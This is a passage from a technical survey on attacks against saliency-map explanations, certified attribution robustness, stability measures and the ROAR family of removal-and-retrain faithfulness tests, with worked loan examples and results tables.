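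For comparison, they also moved each pixel value up or down at random by the full amount allowed. With changes of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30 percent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods, though the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. The top-k and centre attacks did far more damage than this random noise, and the two did about equal damage as measured by top-k intersection and Spearman's rho. However, the centre attack changed the maps most visibly, and the shift in the centre of mass matched visible change better than either of those measures did.

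Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Starting from a picture $x$, they searched for an altered picture $x'$ that minimised

$$\|A(x')-t\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $t$ is the target map, usually the explanation of some other picture, and the second term holds the model's outputs still. They ran this on 100 ImageNet pictures for each of six explanation methods, with a VGG-16 classifier. The new maps closely resembled their targets, the predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. One map even spelled out that the explanation was manipulated.

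The attack minimised squared error, which works well as an objective because it is smooth and penalises every pixel that is far from its target. Squared error was also one of three measures of success, along with SSIM and Pearson correlation, but it is weak evidence because the attack had already minimised it. Its values are also hard to interpret. Each map was scaled to sum to one, so the average score in a 224 by 224 map is about 0.00002, and even two unrelated maps of noise would have a mean squared error of about a billionth. SSIM and Pearson correlation are more convincing because the attack did not optimise them directly.

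### Why the prediction can stand still

In the credit model, an attribution can change while the output stays the same. An applicant with income 3 and savings 1.9 scores 6, and so does one with income 2.9 and savings 2, but the gradient is (2, 0, 0) for the first and (0, 3, 0) for the second. On a chart of income against savings, all applicants who score 6 lie on an L-shaped line with its corner at (3, 2). The gradient is at right angles to this line, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner.

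With more inputs, the line becomes a surface. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that if $n$ is the gradient scaled to unit length, then for two nearby inputs $p$ and $q$ with the same output,

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|_2\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_S(p,q)\le\beta C\,d_S(p,q).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the maximum curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood and $d_S$ is the distance along the surface, which can be longer than the straight-line distance. For example, the two applicants are 0.14 apart in a straight line and 0.2 apart around the corner. The last inequality holds for softplus networks, with a constant $C$ that depends on the weights. A ReLU network corresponds to an infinite $\beta$ because its surfaces have sharp corners, so the bound guarantees nothing for it.

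Their remedy is to compute the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus with $\beta$ near 1, which rounds off the corners. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful, and the method needs one pass through the network where SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. However, the map now explains the copy, while the original network still makes the predictions. At low $\beta$, the gradient maps came to resemble those of quite different methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. The smoothed maps may therefore be less faithful to the original network, which needs a separate test.

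Ghorbani, Abid and Zou offer a further explanation based on the number of inputs. Take a model $g(w^\top x)$, whose gradient is $w\,g'(w^\top x)$. If an attacker changes every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, each score changes by a fraction

$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

With random signs, $\|w\|_2$ would typically replace $\|w\|_1$. If the weights are equal, the attack is therefore stronger than the noise by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs, as in the earlier example of a sampled maximum. This fits their finding that small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet images.

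In this example, however, the fraction is the same for every feature, so the attack only makes the whole map larger or smaller. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou scale each map to sum to one, which removes this change. The features' proportions can change only if the model combines several terms with different weights, as the credit model does.

They also stress that the gradient is correct before and after an attack, as it was for the two loan applicants. A successful attack on a gradient map is therefore at least as much evidence about the network as about the method.

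### Training against one distance and scoring on another

A defence against these attacks usually adds a penalty on some distance $D$ to the training objective. If researchers then score the result with the same $D$, the defence will look better than it is. Training may have reduced $D$ without making the explanation less fragile, for example by shrinking the network's gradients, which Joo and colleagues proved can satisfy an L2 criterion. The score also depends on the attack used for testing, as R2ET's results on brain graphs showed.

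Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, trained and tested on different measures. Their IG-NORM method adds the penalty

$$\lambda\max_{x'}\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1$$

to the ordinary training loss. $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ uses Integrated Gradients to divide the change in loss between an input and a perturbed copy among the features. A variant, IG-SUM-NORM, also trains the network to predict correctly on perturbed copies. They then attacked the explanations with Ghorbani, Abid and Zou's method and measured top-k intersection and Kendall's tau.

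| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Top-k intersection (%) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.9 | 39.0 | 0.461 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 85.7 | 46.1 | 0.625 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-NORM | 85.1 | 59.2 | 0.617 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.4 | 72.1 | 0.675 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.8 | 8.1 | 0.498 |
| Flower | Adversarial | 83.8 | 55.9 | 0.778 |
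| Flower | IG-NORM | 85.3 | 64.7 | 0.759 |
| Flower | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4 | 66.3 | 0.797 |

Adversarial training protects only the predictions, yet it accounts for most of the improvement on the flower pictures. Compared with adversarial training, IG-NORM raises top-k intersection by 9 to 13 points but slightly lowers Kendall's tau. IG-SUM-NORM beats adversarial training on both measures on all four datasets. Chen, Wu and colleagues describe their models as consistently better at keeping attributions stable, which is true of IG-SUM-NORM but not of IG-NORM.

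They chose Kendall's tau over Spearman's rho because rho often seemed too high when they looked at the maps. Tau is normally lower than rho for the same pair of rankings, so its lower values don't in themselves make it the better measure.

The measures disagree more in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023). Wang and Kong attacked the top 100 pixels of Integrated Gradients maps for MNIST networks trained in six ways.

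| Training | Kendall's tau | Mean L2 distance | Mean angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES + IGR (penalises the angle) | 0.454 | 1.30 | 17.6 |
| AdvAAT (penalises low correlation) | 0.379 | 1.63 | 11.3 |
| TRADES (a form of adversarial training) | 0.213 | 1.18 | 16.0 |
| Adversarial training | 0.185 | 0.35 | 15.4 |
| IG-NORM | 0.156 | 0.68 | 16.5 |
| ART (aligns the map with the image) | 0.144 | 1.42 | 12.8 |

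Adversarial training ranks first by L2 distance but fourth by tau, while AdvAAT ranks last by L2 distance and first by angle. The network trained to keep the angle small has the largest angle of all, but also the highest tau. Wang and Kong see support for cosine similarity as a substitute for tau in the theoretical limits they calculated for the angle, but the measured angles in the table don't support it.

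### A bound from the steepest direction

An attack gives only a lower bound on how far an attribution can move, since a better search might move it further, but a proof can set an upper bound. Wang and Kong derive an upper bound for gradient-based methods as follows.

1. Assume that the attribution changes linearly near the input, so that $A(x+\delta)=A(x)+J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the inputs.
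2. A matrix stretches a vector by at most its largest singular value, here $\xi$. For changes of length up to $\epsilon$, this gives $\|A(x+\delta)-A(x)\|_2\le\xi\epsilon$. The worst change points along a particular direction $v$, and $-v$ does equal damage.
3. Now require the predicted class to stay ahead of its closest rival. For Integrated Gradients and other methods whose scores add up to the output, the allowed changes form one side of a flat boundary, and $\delta=0$ lies on that side. At least one of the two worst changes is on the same side, so the requirement does not lower the bound.
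4. The new attribution lies within a distance $T=\xi\epsilon$ of the old one. The angle between them is largest where a line from the origin just touches the ball of radius $T$ around $A(x)$, so if $T\le\|A(x)\|_2$,

$$\cos\big(A(x),A(x+\delta)\big)\ge\sqrt{1-\frac{T^2}{\|A(x)\|_2^2}}.$$

For the attribution $a=(0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0)$, which has length 0.68, a limit of $T=0.2$ means an angle of at most 17 degrees and a cosine of at least 0.96. If the attacker may instead change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable even under the linear assumption, so Wang and Kong use a looser bound.

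The bound can fail because it relies on a linear assumption. In the tests with L2-limited changes, up to 6.2 percent of attacked attributions moved further than the bound allowed, although on CIFAR-10 the share never exceeded 0.42 percent. Those tests used an attack designed to change predictions, and one aimed at the attributions might have exceeded the bound more often. Wang and Kong therefore also measure the actual change along $v$ and raise the bound if that change exceeds it. None of their attacks exceeded the corrected bound, but checking a single direction does not prove that it always holds.

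The bound is loose for most inputs. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average change was 0.039 and the average bound was 0.253. The calculation requires a softplus version of the network, because $J$ is zero almost everywhere for the gradient of a ReLU network.

### Certificates for averaged attributions

Averaging the attribution over noisy copies of the input avoids the linear assumption. The resulting guarantee, called a certificate, covers the averaged attribution, not the original one. Certificates for classifiers that use this method likewise cover only the smoothed classifier that the noise produces. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such guarantees, describes this smoothing and how the certifier estimates the smoothed classifier's outputs by sampling.

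Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average the attribution over every input within a distance $r$. Call the result $h(x)$. An attack of length $\epsilon$ shifts the ball of inputs that goes into the average, but the part shared by the old and new balls contributes equally to both averages. If no single attribution is larger than $G$, the average therefore moves by at most

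$$s=G\,\frac{\text{volume that lies in only one of the balls}}{\text{volume of one ball}}.$$

They conclude from this that the cosine similarity is at least $\|h(x)\|/\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2+s^2}$ for any network with bounded attributions. The certified lower bounds were 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. A cosine of 0.30, the highest bound on ImageNet, still allows the attribution map to turn by 73 degrees.

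The formula also seems too optimistic. It gives the angle for a shift at right angles to $h(x)$, but a shift that also shortens the map turns it further, which step 4 of the 2023 bound allows for. If $s$ is greater than $\|h(x)\|$, the map could reverse direction. All the published certified values are below 0.71, which implies that $s$ is that large.

The argument also puts no useful limit on the change unless the balls overlap. In the most favourable ImageNet setting ($r=3.5$, $\epsilon=0.5$), the paper's own volume formula gives practically no overlap for a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture. Half the volume would overlap only at a radius of about 144, which is enough noise to obscure the picture. On MNIST, none of 200,000 attacked images per setting broke the bound, but this shows only that those attacks failed.

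Smoothing did not always help against attacks either. On CIFAR-10, it raised Kendall's tau for Integrated Gradients from 0.17 to 0.38 on an ordinary network but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.45 on one trained with IG-NORM. Yeh and colleagues had found that smoothing improves stability, and Wang and Kong attribute the disagreement to Yeh and colleagues' use of L2 distance.

A certificate for single pixels rests on firmer ground. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, reduce each map to a yes or no for every pixel: is it in the top $K$ percent? They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to 100 copies of the picture and certify a pixel if they can be confident that more than a share $q$ of all noisy copies would give the same answer. Otherwise they abstain. The majority answer for a certified pixel then stays the same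 for any change of L2 length up to

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Moving the centre of the noise by $R$ can lower the share from $q$ to one half at worst. The result holds for any model and any explanation method, with a confidence of 99.9 percent in their experiments.

With $\sigma=0.15$ and $q=0.75$, the radius is 0.10. This is very small if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each value by only 0.07 of a brightness level on a 255-level scale. Changing every value by 8 levels, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou allowed, gives an L2 distance of about 12.

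Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer, using 100 images. For maps computed at the input, they certified the most pixels for RISE, which scores pixels by the model's outputs under random masks, followed by LRP. They certified almost no pixels for the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. Every method did better with maps from the final layer, but the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation did well there only because their ResNet-18 maps were nearly constant grids, which located objects no better than chance.

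The share of certified pixels can also mislead. If $K$ is 5 and the map is pure noise, any given pixel falls outside the top 5 percent in about 95 percent of copies. This is well above the 75 percent threshold, so with enough samples every pixel would be certified as unimportant. The share certified as important is more informative.

### Bounds for methods that remove features

SHAP, LIME, RISE and occlusion (which covers part of the input and records how the output changes) depend on the model's outputs and not on its gradients, so a bound is possible for the original model, without smoothing. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) assumes that the output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input and never exceeds $B$ in size.

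The bound depends partly on how the method fills in a removed feature. With fixed values, or random values from the dataset, the output for an incomplete input changes by at most $L$ times the change in the remaining features. If the replacements must fit the remaining features, this factor rises to $L+2BM$, where $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of suitable replacements changes with those features. For two standardised, normally distributed features, $M$ is 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.0 at a correlation of 0.99. Filling in realistic values can therefore weaken the guarantee considerably when features are highly correlated.

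The bound also depends on how the method combines these outputs. Each Shapley value is an average difference between two outputs, so with fixed or random replacements it changes by at most $2L\|x-x'\|_2$. Over $d$ features this gives

$$\|A(x)-A(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2.$$

RISE averages single outputs, which halves the limit. The same reasoning applies when the model changes, provided the two models' outputs are close on every input that the removal step creates.

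In the credit model, $L$ is 3 and $d$ is 3, so a change of 0.2 in income can move the SHAP scores by at most 2.08. They moved by 0.32. The plain gradient moved by 3.61, and it has no bound of this form because it jumps at the kink. SHAP's guarantee is much weaker for pictures because the factor $2\sqrt d$ is 776 with 150,528 inputs. Exact Shapley values are also too slow to compute for most models, and estimating them by sampling adds an error that the bound doesn't include.

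### Hard and soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use "stability" for a different property in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They treat an explanation as a set of features, such as the top-ranked quarter, and hide everything else. Then they reveal a few more features and check whether the model's prediction stays the same. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME had selected, but switched to "coral reef" when three more patches appeared.

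An explanation is hard stable with radius $r$ if no addition of up to $r$ features changes the prediction. Soft stability is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged, which Jin and colleagues estimate by trying random ones. To be within a margin $m$ of the true share, except with probability $p$, they need

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2m^2}$$

samples, or 738 for a margin of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence. This works for any model and any explanation method.

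They also certify "hard" stability by sampling, but this gives a weaker guarantee than the definition requires. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, one can be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of additions would change it. For a picture of 196 patches with 49 in the explanation, there are 10,879 ways to add at most two patches, and as many as 543 could still change the prediction.

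An older method, MuS, gives a hard guarantee, but only for a smoothed model that averages its predictions over randomly masked inputs. If each feature stays visible with probability $\lambda$, the guarantee covers at most $1/(2\lambda)$ added features, or two patches at $\lambda=0.25$. Lowering $\lambda$ raises this limit but makes the model less accurate.

These tests check whether the selected features are enough to keep the prediction the same, which is closer to measuring faithfulness than to comparing two attributions. On image models, LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than the gradient-based methods, although LIME was among the least stable methods when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola perturbed the input. Both findings can be true, because LIME could select different patches for each noisy copy of an image while every selection still kept the prediction the same.

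## ROAR: removing features and retraining the model

Soft stability measures whether a few selected features are enough to keep a prediction the same. ROAR instead deletes the top-ranked features and retrains the model.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the procedure for image classifiers:

1. Train a classifier, then use the explanation method to score every pixel in every training and test image.
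2. Rank the pixels within each image and replace the top share with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Do this five times and average the accuracies, because training runs differ slightly.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels deleted, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

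The attribution method scores better when the retrained model's accuracy is lower. If accuracy stays as high as it does after random deletion, the method was no better than random selection at finding informative pixels.

### A loan example

Suppose half of a lender's past customers repaid their loans, and the records hold three yes-or-no entries for each customer. High income matches repayment in 90 percent of cases, savings in 70 percent, and postcode in 50 percent, which is no better than chance. The entries' errors are independent. The best model predicts repayment from income alone and is right 90 percent of the time.

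| Entry deleted from each record | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Income | 70% |
| Savings | 90% |
| Postcode | 90% |
| One entry at random | 83.3% |

A method that ranks income first beats random deletion by 13.3 points. One that ranks postcode first does 6.7 points worse than random.

### The reason for retraining

A test that takes less computation than ROAR deletes pixels only from the test images and keeps the original model. These images are unlike any in the model's training data, and it may fail for that reason alone. When Hooker and colleagues deleted a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet images, the accuracy of a ResNet50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. A network retrained on such images reached 63.5 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than lost information. Sarpong and Commey count ROAR among the more defensible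 tests of faithfulness because it controls for this effect.

But retraining also changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues use artificial data to illustrate why retraining is needed. Only four of the 16 features carry information about the label, and all 16 share strong noise. Deleting the other 12 features quickly ruins the original model but does not harm a retrained one. They conclude that, without retraining, the test wrongly gives a high score to a ranking that puts the 12 useless features first.

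The original model does use those 12 features, though. The best linear model for these data gives them weight to subtract the shared noise from the four informative features. An attribution that gave the 12 features high scores would be faithful to that model, but ROAR would give it a lower score. ROAR measures how much a new model can learn from the remaining data, which is related to, but not the same as, what the original model relied on.

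### Most methods lost to random deletion

Hooker and colleagues tested ResNet50 classifiers on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). As controls, they used random deletion and a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in a picture without using the model. They also tested two variants of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

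The table gives accuracies on Food 101, where the classifier reached 84.5 percent on intact pictures. The last column comes from the reverse test, Keep And Retrain (KAR), which keeps only the top-ranked pixels, so a high accuracy is good. All three SmoothGrad-type methods in the table use the plain gradient.

| Method | Top 10% deleted | Top 50% deleted | Top 90% deleted | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
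| Random pixels | 80.7 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Sobel filter | 81.2 | 78.9 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| Plain gradient | 83.8 | 83.1 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.0 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 80.1 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 77.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 79.3 | 64.8 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 79.6 | 67.4 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all did worse than random deletion, and the pattern was similar across datasets. With 90 percent of pixels deleted on ImageNet, accuracy was 66.8 percent for the plain gradient and 68.2 percent for Integrated Gradients, compared with 63.5 percent for random deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad lowered it to 11.1 and 10.4 percent.

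In Hooker and colleagues' figures, Guided Backpropagation does slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10 percent of the pixels are removed, although they describe it as worse than random at every level of removal.

KAR, the reverse test, ranks the methods very differently. SmoothGrad comes first on Food 101, and the two methods that did best on ROAR fall well behind Integrated Gradients. Hooker and colleagues consider KAR the weaker test because its scores for the methods span a narrower range. But a test can separate methods widely and still rank them wrongly, and later objections to ROAR help explain why the two tests disagree.

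### Stable and unstable methods can have the same score

ROAR computes one attribution per image and uses it only to choose which pixels to delete, so it never compares the attributions of similar inputs.

The sizes of the scores also have no effect, because ROAR uses only their order. Doubling every score would leave the retrained accuracy unchanged. At any one removal level, the order matters only in determining which pixels are removed.

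Two methods can have the same ROAR scores even when one is much less stable, as a variation on the loan records shows. In this version, savings is an exact copy of income, and the model uses both equally. One method always ranks income first and savings second. Another orders the two at random, so its top feature changes half the time, even between almost identical customers. Removing the top feature leaves 90 percent accuracy for both methods, because a copy remains, and removing the top two leaves 50 percent for both. Their ROAR scores are therefore the same at every level.

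A constant map can get a good ROAR score. In the original loan records, a method that selects income for every customer, without using the model, gets the best possible result, 70 percent. A method that always selects postcode is equally stable but scores worse than random.

Real attributions can also differ while their ROAR results agree. *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models* ranked the features of molecules with KernelSHAP, a general method for estimating Shapley values, and with methods designed for particular types of model. The feature importances varied significantly between methods, but the retrained models had broadly similar accuracy whichever method was used.

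This independence makes a removal test useful alongside a stability measure. If two methods are equally stable but only one picks features whose removal hurts accuracy, that method is the better choice. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report both kinds of result in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They added a smoothing step inside adversarially trained networks and measured stability with structural similarity and relative output stability. They then checked faithfulness with ROAD, the removal test without retraining, and found that the more stable maps had not become less faithful. These results don't reflect the model's lower accuracy, which on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, was 66.6 percent with the new method and 96.3 percent with ordinary training.

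### Duplicated features and negative scores

In the earlier loan records with savings as a copy of income, a model might use only income. A correct attribution then gives savings and postcode a score of zero. If postcode is ranked second despite being tied with savings, deleting the top two entries leaves savings in the data and accuracy stays at 90 percent. Deleting two entries at random would leave accuracy at 76.7 percent on average, so ROAR rates this correct attribution below a random ranking.

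Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond by testing many levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. This works if the attribution method ranks all the copies above the useless features, but a faithful method need not do this when the model ignores some of the copies. For models that use only a few of their inputs, such as a decision stump, they advise recomputing the attribution after each retraining. They thought this was unnecessary for deep networks, and their experiments were too large for it to be practical.

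*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies another source of surviving information. Many methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so the most negative ones are removed last. But a feature often lowers the probability of one class because it supports a similar class more strongly, and the retrained network can learn from it.

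On Food 101, keeping only the pixels with the highest 10 percent of Integrated Gradients scores gave 82.4 percent accuracy, and keeping only those with the lowest 10 percent gave 80.9 percent. Both are far above the 68 percent for random pixels, as expected if the informative pixels lie at both ends of the ranking.

Cai and colleagues propose ranking pixels by absolute score. In their illustration with Integrated Gradients, removing 90 percent of the features in this order left accuracy about 6 percent lower than random deletion did. Hooker and colleagues had already found that squaring the scores, which produces the same ranking, made the basic methods slightly better than random. The gain was small compared with that of SmoothGrad-Squared, so negative scores explain only part of the original results.

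Absolute scores do not solve the problem of duplicate features, so Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top features and retrain, because a faithful attribution should at least preserve what the model used, whether or not other features duplicate it.

### Information in the shape of the deleted area

Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and ROAR paints over the marked pixels in a flat colour. The retrained network can still classify the picture from the position of the painted area, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good attribution a bad score.

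Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested how much the shape of the deleted region reveals about an image's class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which record whether each pixel was deleted and contain no colours. With masks from one method, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on the full pictures.

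They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered picture, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side governs the accuracy a retrained network can reach. On the right, the first term is the information in the surviving pixel values, which is what the experimenter wants to know. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask would add to the altered picture. If the deleted pixels all have the same colour, the picture reveals the mask, so the third term is close to zero and almost nothing offsets the second. If the deleted pixels are hard to spot, the second and third terms nearly cancel.

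Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), hides the deletion by setting each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four adjacent ones and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Some neighbours will also be missing, so the software solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise the exact averages. The filled pictures look ordinary enough that ROAD skips retraining, and the ranking of methods was much the same with and without retraining.

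The method used to fill in removed pixels can reverse the ranking of attribution methods. Rong and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with three variants of it, retraining the network each time. The SmoothGrad variant ranked last of the four with a flat colour but first with the new filling, while the VarGrad variant fell from second to last. Leakage would also account for SmoothGrad's odd results on Food 101. If the mask reveals the class, accuracy stays high both when the top pixels are removed and when only they are kept, which lowers a method's score under ROAR and raises it under KAR.

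Cai and colleagues object that the way ROAD fills in removed pixels does not match what some attribution methods explain. Integrated Gradients with a black reference image divides among the pixels the difference between the model's output for the picture and its output for a black image. ROAD tests a different change because it replaces the top-ranked pixels with the colours of their neighbours.

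### Smooth maps score better

Leakage makes good methods look worse, but the shape of the deleted area can also make a map look better than it is. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each picture in CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, in two ways that did not depend on the model. The retrained network had 71 percent accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, and 28 percent when they formed one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. At 90 percent deletion, the figures were 62 and 5 percent. Accuracy was lower with the rectangle because the middle of a large block, unlike a scattered pixel, has no intact pixels nearby from which to infer it.

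ROAR should therefore favour maps whose high scores lie close together. Song and colleagues slightly blurred the maps of several methods before ranking the pixels. Blurring does not use the model, so it cannot add information about how the model decides. Yet it lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD did not fix the problem, since blurring improved its scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

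Across unblurred methods, the roughness of the masks alone accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level. An earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) is consistent with this. Grad-CAM had beaten the paper's method on CIFAR-10, and the suspected reason was that Grad-CAM's maps were smoother. Smoothing the method's own maps closed the gap.

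SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad probably owe much of their success on ROAR to deleting whole objects. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to do this, while the other methods deleted pixels spread across the picture. Removing a whole object destroys information about it, so the low accuracy after retraining reflects a real loss. But it gives little evidence that the map reflects the model, because deleting a rectangle chosen without using the model can have a similar effect.

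The bias matters when ROAR is paired with a stability measure, because blurry maps also change less under small shifts of the picture. A method could score best on both merely by being blurry. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the roughness of the maps along with the ROAR score. Random rectangles would be a useful second control alongside random pixels.

### Cost, and the lack of a score for single maps

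To run ROAR, Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 networks. ROAR also requires the explanation method to score every training image, while other tests need scores for only some of the test images. Rong and colleagues found that evaluating one explanation method on CIFAR-10 took 65 minutes with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD.

As a compromise, Cai and colleagues retrain only the last layer of the network being explained, using pictures that contain the top-ranked features. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The evaluation also stays closer to the original model because the earlier layers do not change.

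ROAR scores a method by its average effect across many pictures, so it cannot assess a single map, even with more computing power. A method could point to the right pixels in most pictures and fail badly on an unusual one, and the average would barely change. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) left ROAR out of their tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* for this reason and because of the computation it requires.

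### Recursive ROAR for text

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text and dealt with duplicated information by recomputing the attributions. They masked the 10 percent of words with the highest attributions, retrained the model, computed new attributions with it and masked the next 10 percent, repeating this until no words remained.

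If a film review contains both "great" and "liked", either word is enough to show that the review is positive, so a model may rely on "great" alone. Ordinary ROAR masks "great" and then continues down the original ranking, where "liked" may be far from the top. In the recursive version, the retrained model has to rely on "liked", and a faithful method will identify it as the next word to mask. In the loan records with a duplicate entry, the model retrained without income likewise uses savings, and deleting savings lowers accuracy to 50 percent.

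On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, with a linear model's weights as the attribution, recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct ranking, but ordinary ROAR did not. On real medical records about diabetes, which repeat a lot of information, the plain gradient was faithful only according to recursive ROAR.

To summarise a whole curve, Madsen and colleagues use the relative area between curves (RACU):

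$$\mathrm{RACU}=\frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and accuracy with everything masked}}.$$

A method that does only as well as random deletion scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. In the original loan records, accuracy is 90 percent with all features intact. It falls to 70 percent after income is deleted and to 50 percent after savings is also deleted, then stays at 50 percent after postcode is deleted. Random deletion gives 83.3, 70 and 50 percent at the same three steps, so RACU is 45 percent.

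The experiments used eight text datasets and two kinds of model that are now old and small, an LSTM with attention and RoBERTa. No attribution method was best in every case. With RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients scored 57 percent on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, but −28 percent on a synthetic question-answering task, though the second figure was very uncertain. Hooker and colleagues had found much the same pattern across their three image datasets, but the variation between these text tasks suggests that the image results are not a safe guide to other tasks.

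Recomputing does not stop class information from leaking. If a method marks "bad" as important only in negative reviews, masking removes the word from those reviews. Any remaining "bad" then signals a positive review, and the retrained model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues also point out that repeated retraining evaluates a type of model on a task rather than a particular trained model.

A follow-up, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), removes the need for retraining. Its method trains the language model from the start to handle masked words, so an experimenter can mask words in stages and use the same model throughout. Unlike ROAR, the test then works even for a single text.

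### How rankings shift after each removal

The Normalized Movement Rate uses the same cycle of deletion and retraining to measure stability. In *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods*, Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023) describe a procedure that ranks the features over the whole dataset, deletes the top one, retrains the model and ranks the remaining features again. It then adds up the number of places those features have moved and divides the sum by the largest possible total. The procedure repeats these steps until two features are left, then averages the results.

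Suppose the ranking was A, B, C, D. Without A, the order should be B, C, D. If it is C, B, D instead, B and C have each moved one place, for a total of two. A full reversal of three features gives the largest possible total, four, so the movement rate for this step is 2/4, or 0.5. A rate of 0 means the order never changed.

Salih and colleagues used nine heart measurements from 2,000 people to predict sex. They trained five kinds of classifier, all about 84 percent accurate, and ranked the measurements with SHAP.

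| Classifier | Normalized Movement Rate |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.14 |
| Decision tree | 0.43 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression | 0.57 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.58 |

Every row used the same explanation method, so the large differences come from how each classifier handles overlapping measurements. When Salih and colleagues replaced the nine measurements with four uncorrelated combinations of them, four of the five classifiers gave identical rankings.

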